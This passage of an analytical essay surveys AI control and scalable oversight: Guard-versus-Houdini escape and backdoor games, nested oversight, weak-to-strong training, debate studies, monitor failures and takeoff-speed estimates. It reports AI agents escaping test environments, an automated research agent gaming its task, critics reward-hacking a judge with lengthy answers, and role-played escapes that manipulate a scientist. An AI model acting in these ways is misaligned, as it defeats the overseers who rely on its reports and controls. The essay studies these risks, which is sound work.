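In September 2026, OpenAI used AI to solve one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

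Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company's account of the work. The agents reached the solution about 88 hours after the first one started. While solving it, they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model writes. If a token is three-quarters of a word, someone reading 250 words a minute as a full-time job would need more than 3,000 years to read it all.

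Nobody had to read the whole proof to know that it was right. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, translated it into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Translation and checking took 17 hours. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that the model that found the proof was more capable than GPT-6 Astra. A weaker AI and a proof checker were therefore enough to confirm a proof that people had failed to find for decades, and the result would have been just as certain if the agents had been hostile.

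This is good evidence against the idea that an AI must be beyond control before it can do something its makers could not. It is weaker evidence that U lies below B, because the project did not test whether the agents could have escaped. Agents that were able to escape but not inclined to would have produced the same proof, and other AI agents did escape their test environments in 2026.

The proof was also not decisive in the sense Yudkowsky or Carlsmith had in mind. Kovac reported in *What does OpenAI's fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?* that practical uses may be years away, if they ever come. And the proof doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

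The way the project began even supports Yudkowsky's premise that a lead doesn't last. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on related problems, with extensive help from AI. OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about their work, and had its own proof four days later. Credit for the result is in dispute, and OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work. A cautious developer may not stay ahead for long if a rumor is enough to make a rival set its agents to work on the same result.

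Some safety work, including the proofs of software security that Carlsmith hopes to get from AIs, is like the Navier–Stokes problem in that overseers could accept a proof from an AI they didn't trust at all.

Overseers would still have to decide what the AI should prove. OpenAI's proof is about a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, and Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they care about. The mathematicians had an official version of their problem, but nobody has yet written "this AI will not turn against its overseers" in a form that a computer could check.

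## How oversight degrades as the gap grows: the experiments

When no proof checker can settle whether an AI's work is sound, overseers have to judge it themselves or get other AIs to help. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems. Most people in the dispute expect such supervision to get worse as the gap widens, but few have tried to measure how much worse. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this with games in which one language model tries to fool another.

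### Ratings for overseers and escapers

Engels and colleagues call the overseer the Guard and the model that tries to evade it the Houdini. Both get Elo ratings, a system from competitive chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

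An evenly matched Guard wins half its games. A Guard 200 points behind wins 24 per cent, one 400 points behind wins 9 per cent, and one 800 points behind wins 1 per cent. The chance of winning falls smoothly as the gap grows, so oversight does not suddenly fail at any particular gap.

The formula also implies that a Guard needs a large lead to be reliable. American regulators want the yearly risk of damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000, and Engels and colleagues would like to judge oversight by similar numbers. To lose only one game in 10,000, a Guard would have to be about 1,600 points ahead of the Houdini. By that standard, restraints could become inadequate well before an AI catches up with its overseers.

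Each model has a general rating and several game ratings. The general rating stands in for overall ability and comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The game ratings come from the model's results in each game, with separate ratings for playing as Guard and as Houdini. The formula uses only the game ratings, which are closer to the capability gap that matters for restraints.

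Engels and colleagues assume a simple relationship between a model's general ability and its skill at a game. Below some level of general ability, the model can't really play, and small improvements make no difference. Above that level, each extra point of general ability adds a fixed number of points, m (the slope), to its game rating. Eventually the model plays as well as anyone can and further ability adds nothing, as in tic-tac-toe, where two superintelligent players would still draw every game.

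The researchers tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Language models wrote programs to play it, and the ratings showed all three phases, with some noise among the weaker models. In the oversight games, the data often showed only part of the pattern. The estimates below assume that skill keeps rising linearly.

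### Four games

The study used 14 models with general ratings from 1103 to 1377. In Mafia, a party game, the Guards are five villagers who try to identify and vote out a secret Mafia member before too few villagers are left. In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard is the judge who has to pick the correct answer.

In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a flaw in a working program, and the Guard judges whether the program looks suspicious. Wargames is a role-playing game set at a fictional AI company. The Houdini plays an AI that wants to escape, the Guard plays its monitor, and another model narrates five simulated months and then decides whether the AI escaped.

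Engels and colleagues fitted lines to the results and used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

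At this gap, the judge in Debate is barely better than chance, since a coin toss would be right half the time. That high baseline makes the result look much better than those for the other three games, which a random player would almost never win.

The figures for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data, since the strongest and weakest models in the study differed by 274 points. They also assume intermediate steps that help the overseer, with other AIs between the first Guard and the final Houdini. The team's online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success close to zero once the gap passes about 1,000 points, although the paper's estimate for Debate levels off near 50 per cent.

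### Why the same gap can matter a lot or a little

The slopes determine how much harm a gap does. Suppose the Guard has general ability x and the Houdini has x + d. If both are on the rising part of their lines, with slopes m_G and m_H, the Houdini's lead in the game is

h + (m_H − m_G)x + m_H d

where h is a constant that reflects how much the rules favor the Houdini from the start.

The last term is the effect of the gap. If m_H is 0.25, a general gap of 400 points gives the Houdini an extra 100 points in the game. In an otherwise even contest, that lowers the Guard's chance of winning from 50 to 36 per cent. If m_H is 2, the same gap gives the Houdini an extra 800 points, and the Guard's chance falls to 1 per cent.

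The middle term bears on the optimistic view that overseers who use capable AI can keep up indefinitely. If the Guard's slope is steeper, a constant gap in general ability becomes easier to manage as both sides improve. With slopes of 1 for the Guard and 0.5 for the Houdini, the Guard gains 100 points on the Houdini in the game each time both gain 200 in general ability. If the slopes are swapped, the Guard loses 100 points each time, even though it has kept pace in general ability.

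In Debate, more capable models were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges were better at finding the truth. Because the debaters oppose each other, improvements on both sides largely cancel out. This pattern held on three of the four sets of questions, and on the fourth, ability made little difference. The result depends on the debaters opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AIs might collude instead.

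Backdoor Code is more worrying for overseers, because the Houdini's slope was much steeper than the Guard's. However, the stronger Houdinis did better mainly because they more often produced a flaw that worked. They were no better than weaker models at hiding a working flaw. The steep slope may therefore reflect programming skill more than deception, and it could flatten once models can produce a working flaw every time.

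In Wargames, the Guard gained more from added ability than Houdini did, but oversight still had its lowest success rate there. This suggests that the Guard started far behind. Stronger Houdinis hardly did better than weak ones, perhaps because all the models used similar mixes of strategies. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the Guard starts ahead and gains more from added ability.

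### Overseeing a strong AI in steps

Some developers hope to use a trusted AI to oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee a stronger one still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. They estimate how likely this is to work, which bears on whether restrained AIs could help make their successors trustworthy.

Suppose both slopes are 1 and the final AI is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability but only 100 points ahead in the game. A Guard facing a Houdini of equal general ability would then be 300 points ahead, so the rules must favor the Guard.

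1. With one step, the first overseer faces the final AI directly, 100 points behind, and succeeds 36 per cent of the time.
2. With two steps, each Houdini is only 200 points above its Guard in general ability, which leaves the Guard 100 points ahead in the game. Each step succeeds 64 per cent of the time. Both have to succeed, so the overall chance is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41 per cent.
3. With four steps, each Guard is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76 per cent of the time. The chance that all four succeed is only 33 per cent.

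With smaller steps, each Guard faces a weaker opponent, but there are more steps, and each one is another chance to fail. Even against an AI no more capable than itself, this Guard would win only 85 per cent of the time, so ten steps would all succeed at most about 20 per cent of the time, however small they were.

If the rules gave the Guard no advantage over an equal, every step would fail at least half the time, and a single step would be best. Making the game more favorable to the Guard helps more than adding steps. If the Guard's advantage over an equal were 600 points instead of 300, two steps would succeed 83 per cent of the time.

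Developers would have to succeed again with each new generation of AI. With an 83 per cent chance of success each time, their chance of still being in control would fall below half by the fourth generation. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring the safety of such a process by its half-life, the time until the chance that developers are still in control falls to half.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tests single games and calculates the results of longer chains by assuming the steps are independent. A flaw shared by all the Guards would undermine that assumption, an objection similar to the one Drexler's critics raise. The calculation also assumes that a Houdini that loses becomes a trustworthy Guard for the next step. But losing a game doesn't change an AI's goals, so developers would still have to use each success to give the AI better ones.

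The games also differ greatly from real escapes. The models played Houdini because a prompt told them to, and planning an escape in a story is easier than carrying one out. The narrator in Wargames often reused stock material. In 12 per cent of the transcripts, the scientist the AI tried to manipulate was called Dr. Anya Sharma, the name of a character on a chatbot website. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to people.

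The exact percentages deserve little weight. The strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, far behind the agents of late 2026, and general ratings from a chat leaderboard partly measure what people like to read. The finding that a gap does far more damage in some tasks than in others is more credible, because it doesn't depend on extending the lines to a 400-point gap.

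### Learning from a weaker teacher

Overseers also shape an AI by training it, and here too they may be less knowledgeable than the AI. In 2023, Burns and colleagues introduced a test of this problem called weak-to-strong training. A weak model labels a set of examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model could simply copy the weak model's mistakes, but ideally it learns the intended task and outperforms the weak model.

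Researchers score the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60, and the student scores 65 when trained on the teacher's labels but could reach 80 with correct ones, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used this problem to test whether AI can do safety research. Two of them spent seven days tuning methods from earlier work and recovered 23 per cent of the gap on a task in which the model predicts which of two chatbot answers is better. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent.

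The teacher and student were the same in both cases, so with the same gap, overseers can lose most of the student's ability or almost none of it, depending on the method. But the improvement did not carry over everywhere. The agents' best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap on mathematics and 47 per cent on programming. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' approach produced no statistically significant improvement in a trial on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic thinks this may be because the trial was early and evaluated only one idea.

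The agents themselves needed oversight. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

Weak-to-strong training tests whether a stronger model can learn from a weaker one that makes unintentional mistakes. The stronger model in these experiments had no goals that would lead it to resist training, whereas an AI with bad goals might only pretend to learn.

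### Debates before a weaker judge

Debate began as a proposal in 2018. Its supporters hope that when two equally capable AIs argue, a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which would let a judge supervise debaters far more capable than itself.

The first experiments gave mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) recounts that studies in 2023 and 2024 found debate helped when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't see. The benefit shrank when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the early success therefore came from giving the judge facts it lacked, which is easier than helping it follow reasoning beyond its ability.

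Elasky and colleagues gave their judges the same information as the debaters. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Hearing the critic as well as the proposer, rather than the proposer alone, clearly improved the judgments in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two.

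Critics helped only when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked their objections. In the unsuccessful pairs, judges tended to summarize what the critic had said without verifying it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. The difference in ability did not explain which pairs benefited. In one pair, the stronger model could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles alone and the judge only 12.5 per cent, yet the critic helped a great deal. In another, the figures were 67.7 and 59 per cent, and the critic didn't help.

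These judges assessed models that weren't being trained to convince them. The problem gets worse when training rewards an AI for the judge's approval, since the AI may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's real accuracy fell.

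When the same model also learned to criticize the solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed high after its peak instead of falling. The peak was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

Kenton and colleagues also replaced the judge with an even weaker one. As expected with a wider gap, the model learned to fool it sooner, but an additional round of debate made up for the difference, so better procedure could compensate for a weaker overseer over this range. But the procedure was fragile. In early trials, the critics learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, which impressed the judge. The researchers had to impose word limits, which also kept honest critics from explaining themselves fully.

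People may make better judges than small AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technical topics that few people know much about. Before the debate, 41.3 per cent of the human judges picked the true statement, and afterwards 57.6 per cent did. People did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

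Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after the debate, while that of a small model called Gemma fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent, worse than a coin toss. The researchers estimated that people and small models were both much further behind the debaters than GPT-5.2 was. Of these two groups, only people improved, so a wide gap didn't prevent debate from helping. But more than two in five human judges were still wrong afterwards, which would be a poor safeguard against a dangerous AI. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, groups were right 65.3 per cent of the time.

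Developers may not yet rely on any of these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Failures without a large gap

Oversight can also fail when the overseers are able to do the job. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew at least some Python to complete short programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had told participants that code could pass these checks and still be wrong.

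Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79 per cent of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but only about half of the cases involved a check that could have exposed the defect. In five cases, a participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't realize what it meant.

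In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have revealed the error, since the balance should have been zero. Participants needed no special talent to understand this test and only had to think of trying it.

Skill still made a difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. But even the advanced programmers left more than two in five defects unfixed in short, simple programs. The tasks were artificial, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher.

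Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. This comparison is weak evidence because only six people contributed to the second figure. If the effect is real, being usually right would make an AI harder to oversee, whatever its ability to deceive.

AI monitors can fail for similar reasons. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine models to read a conversation in which an assistant tells a customer a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and decide whether the assistant had leaked another customer's data. If the wrong address looks as plausible as the right one, no monitor, however intelligent, can do better than chance from that conversation alone. It needs more information, for example from running the same request again with different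 data in the system.

In some leaks, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type in place of an address. A simple 20-line program caught all of these with no false alarms. The nine models averaged 60.9 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Xu found no sign that more capable models did better, although nine models are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Telling the models what to look for raised their average to 83.8 per cent.

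Overseers may also have too much to check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. Unlike the capability gap, it depends on workload, staffing and willingness to pay. Suppose a company's agents make 2,000 changes a day that need review, and its staff properly review 800. The oversight gap is 1,200 changes. If the company runs twice as many agents and staff still review 800 changes, the gap grows to 3,200, even though no agent has become more capable.

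Companies don't always use the capacity they have. The staff in this example might have had time for 1,000 reviews but skipped 200 to meet a deadline. Chan and colleagues note that AI could also narrow the gap by making fewer mistakes, keeping detailed records of its work and helping people check it. They propose ways to measure the gap, such as having companies look back at past work to find out how often their reviewers missed errors, but they don't estimate its present size.

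## How fast the gap would widen

Two developers can agree on how capable an AI must be to defeat their restraints and still disagree about whether to rely on them, if they expect progress at different speeds. A developer who expects AI to take ten years to get from the useful level to the breaking level may rely on the restraints, because that is enough time to finish research programs, train overseers and change laws. One who expects it to take a month would consider them nearly worthless.

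Speed also determines how often overseers have to succeed. In the earlier example of nested oversight, developers had an 83 per cent chance of keeping control of each new generation of AI, and had probably lost it by the fourth. Reaching the fourth generation takes four years if a new one arrives every year, but only eight months if one arrives every two months.

### From hours to centuries

In late 2008, Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed with the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky still expected an AI to improve itself to superintelligence within weeks or hours, so a single project could leave the rest of the world behind. He based this partly on human evolution. Human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, which suggested to him that a modest change in a mind can make it vastly more capable.

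Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from a vast stock of small, separate discoveries, and that no single project could build that stock faster than everyone else combined. He expected AI companies to copy and trade their improvements, as other companies do. But he thought the world as a whole could change quickly. In an article from the same year, he suggested that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might come to double in between a week and a month.

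In the notation used earlier, Yudkowsky expects r, the rate of AI progress, to become enormous while overseers do not improve, so the window would last weeks at most. Hanson expects overseers to be able to buy the same improvements as everyone else, so b would rise with r, and a single AI might never reach the breaking level. Much of their disagreement was therefore about who else would improve along with the AI.

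In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recast the dispute as one about returns on investment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets back when it uses its thinking to improve its thinking. He argued from human evolution that these returns probably do not fall off steeply. That alone does not establish how long the gap would take to widen. An AI could take years to pull away if it gets back only slightly more than it puts in, or days if it gets back far more.

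Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to far beyond it. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, hardly anyone has time to notice what is happening, so only restraints that are already in place can help. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff the least likely, and described the speed with a simple ratio:

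rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the AI more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make progress. Bostrom expected optimization power to grow sharply once the AI did most of the work of improving itself.

Christiano gave the best-known case for a more gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano thought a slow takeoff more likely than a sudden jump, because an AI able to transform the world would probably come after a slightly worse one that had already changed it a great deal.

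He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, he argued, so they were far worse at it than they might have been. Developers are always working to make AI more useful, which leaves less room for a sudden leap.

Christiano's definition implies a window of several years if AI becomes useful for safety work around when it starts to transform the economy. But output may lag behind capability. By late 2026, world output was growing at far below the 19 per cent a year that would double it in four years, although AI was already speeding up research at the leading AI companies. The window could therefore open and close inside a few laboratories before the four-year doubling began.

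Bostrom's durations cover the whole span from human level to strong superintelligence, and the window may be only part of it. If restraints fail a tenth of the way along, a two-year takeoff at a steady pace leaves a window of about ten weeks. The window can also open before AI reaches human level overall, since an AI may be very useful while still worse than people at many things.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

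Yudkowsky's diagram, which places the village idiot right beside Einstein, suggests that AI should pass through the human range quickly. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked at how long this took in particular fields. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to better than the world champion. Go programs took more than 30 years. If general ability improved at a similar pace, overseers would have decades with systems between a poor human performer and an outstanding one.

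Slow progress up to human level does not guarantee slow progress beyond it. Go programs spent three decades within the human range, then moved far beyond it in 19 months. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In October 2017, DeepMind reported that a new program had beaten that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none.

Games are also a poor guide to general ability. For most of those decades, small teams worked on chess and Go with computers far weaker than today's, and with more effort their programs might have crossed the range of human ability much sooner. Image-recognition programs crossed much of the human range within a few years in the 2010s, when researchers had more data and faster chips.

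Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes AI overtaking people even more quickly in one part of AI research. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and tells it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast.

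In 11 months, AI went from below the skilled person's result to far above it on a task that matters for building better AI. Those figures do not mean that the newer model was 13 times as good as a person, because, as Anthropic warns, the possible speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is.

### When AI does the research

The main reason to expect progress to accelerate is the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in 1965, in which AI builds better AI. The loop speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, and dies away otherwise.

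Let λ be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research labor ever spent on it doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Each time the software becomes twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows:

- With λ = 1, each doubling needs twice as much work as the last, and there are twice as many researchers to do it. Every doubling takes 12 months.
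- With λ = 2, each doubling needs only 1.4 times as much work as the last. The doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, then 6, then 4.2.
- With λ = 0.5, each doubling needs four times as much work. The doublings take 12 months, then 24, then 48.

Progress accelerates by itself only if λ is greater than 1, but that alone is not enough for a very fast takeoff. If λ is 1.2, successive doublings take 12, 10.7 and 9.5 months. The starting speed also matters. If full automation makes research eight times as fast at the outset, the first doubling takes six weeks instead of a year.

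In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought gave a central guess of about 1.2 for the returns to research. They thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was plausible, so progress could either accelerate or slow down. They put the chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60 per cent, and the chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one at about 20 per cent.

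*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, likewise notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months. These forecasts are about full automation, which no company has achieved, and the results are very sensitive to λ.

### Chips, experiments and slow reviewers

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and chips do not multiply when software improves. In a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, the pace of software progress is proportional to

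(research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Doubling both labor and computing power doubles the pace, but doubling labor alone multiplies it by only 1.46, so limited computing power lowers λ. If doubling both inputs would produce two doublings of efficiency, doubling labor alone would produce only about 1.1 doublings, which is barely above the threshold.

The formula assumes that clever researchers can partly compensate for scarce chips, and it may overstate how much they can. If an idea works only at large scale, a developer has to run a large experiment to find that out, however many AIs it has. Chan and colleagues cite several analyses of this bottleneck. In one, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found that labor could easily replace computing power under one way of modeling the largest experiments, but could hardly replace it at all under another. Chan and colleagues conclude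 that bottlenecks may dampen the acceleration but that at least some speedup is plausible.

Anthropic points to a more general constraint, Amdahl's law, by which the steps nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole process. If AI does 90 per cent of the work 50 times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole process becomes only about 8.5 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 10 times as fast.

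Human review of code has been one of the slow steps at Anthropic. That should slow a takeoff, but this bottleneck is troubling because the reviewers are part of the oversight. A company can go faster by letting AI approve more of its own work, which raises r and may also lower B. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do hands-on research may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors.

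People also still choose most of the problems. Anthropic tested its models' ability to make such choices by finding 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asking the models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. The models' judgment was improving, but the higher figures come from cases Anthropic picked because the researcher's choice left room for improvement.

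OpenAI's agents still depended on people. According to Fortune (2026), the company said in September that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the work its researchers handed to the agents. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects the human role to shrink quickly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he sees a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

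### Present rates

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without such training had improved by 6 points a year.

Suppose the breaking level is 20 points above the useful level. At 14 points a year, the window lasts about 17 months. At three times that rate, it lasts under six. Nobody knows the real distance. For scale, 20 points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, and its GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored 156.2 about 17 months later.

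Suppose overseers also gained 7 points a year on the same scale, so that the window lasted 34 months. If both rates then tripled, the window would shrink to about 11 months, even though the ratio between the rates was unchanged. Passing laws, constructing buildings and training human experts would still take as long as before.

Points on the index are only a rough measure of skill at escaping, and an imperfect measure even of usefulness. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

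The best public evidence that progress has accelerated comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems and is independent of the companies that build them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data.

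METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, scores were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, the illustrative 17-month window would shrink to nine months.

The estimate is uncertain. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Anthropic's scores may have been catching up after understating its earlier models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

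METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Ben Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to be working. Cotra is at METR but had no part in the assessment. The calculation goes roughly like this:

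1. Overall progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better software. If software alone accounts for a doubling of the overall pace, software progress must have become more than twice as fast. Cotra allows a range of two to three times because the doubling and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the computing power for experiments has not changed, labor must have increased by the square of that, or four to nine times.
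3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase needed by October was probably higher still, at perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, which fits, although people often overestimate how much AI helps them. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The window would then last only months, whatever the capability level at which restraints fail.

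In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli disputes the second step's assumption about computing power. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that the extra computing power would reduce AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute does not settle the matter, because his argument is about computing power for experiments.

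Under Greenblatt's formula, a company needs about 3.5 times as much labor to double the pace of software progress with labor alone, but only twice as much if it also doubles its computing power for experiments. A takeoff that depends on buying chips can go only as fast as companies can get them, and governments could slow it by restricting them. It is better established that progress sped up than why, because the public evidence does not show how much computing power Anthropic added for experiments. AI's share of the speedup therefore remains unclear.

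Outside checks take time too. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. That delay is tolerable in a 17-month window, but it would use up most of a six-month one.

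### Continuous progress and Pachocki's forecast

In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues assume that progress is roughly continuous. This assumption rules out, for example, a single jump from current chatbots to an AI that makes all human economic activity obsolete.

Under this assumption, overseers will have intermediate systems to learn from, but perhaps not for long. If a window contains five generations of models, overseers have 20 months to learn from them when each generation lasts four months, but less than four months when each lasts three weeks. Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could leave very little time to notice and fix problems, in which case they would have AI take on more of the safety work. This is a reasonable response, but it makes overseers more dependent on AIs they may have had little chance to test.

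Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026) that "this speed of progress could be sustained into recursive self-improvement", which he called a strong expectation based on internal results. He thought that if development continued on its current path, the systems of the next few years would probably bring jumps in capability at least as large as those of the previous three years, and would increasingly drive their own development.

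Pachocki gave no date, and outsiders cannot examine the results behind the forecast. He is also forecasting the success of his own company's research program. But his conclusion is unlikely to help promote the company. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Limits on the pace of development would lower r directly.

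He also described pressures that could widen the gap faster. The strongest argument he saw for training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defenses against other AI, so some of the work that raises B also raises r. OpenAI was also finding it harder to rely on its models' written reasoning to tell what they were doing. If overseers lose a method faster than they can replace it, b is negative, and the window closes sooner than it would from AI progress alone. With AI gaining 14 points a year and overseers losing 6, the illustrative 20-point window would last 12 months instead of 17.

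## Whether there is a single superhuman threshold

An AI can outdo every living expert at one task and do worse than a child at another, so its capability doesn't fit on a single scale. Its average ability is a poor guide to whether it can escape. Most of the calculations so far nevertheless use a single scale, with one level at which AI becomes useful and another at which restraints fail. On that scale, "slightly superhuman" and "vastly superhuman" are two points.

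### The jagged frontier

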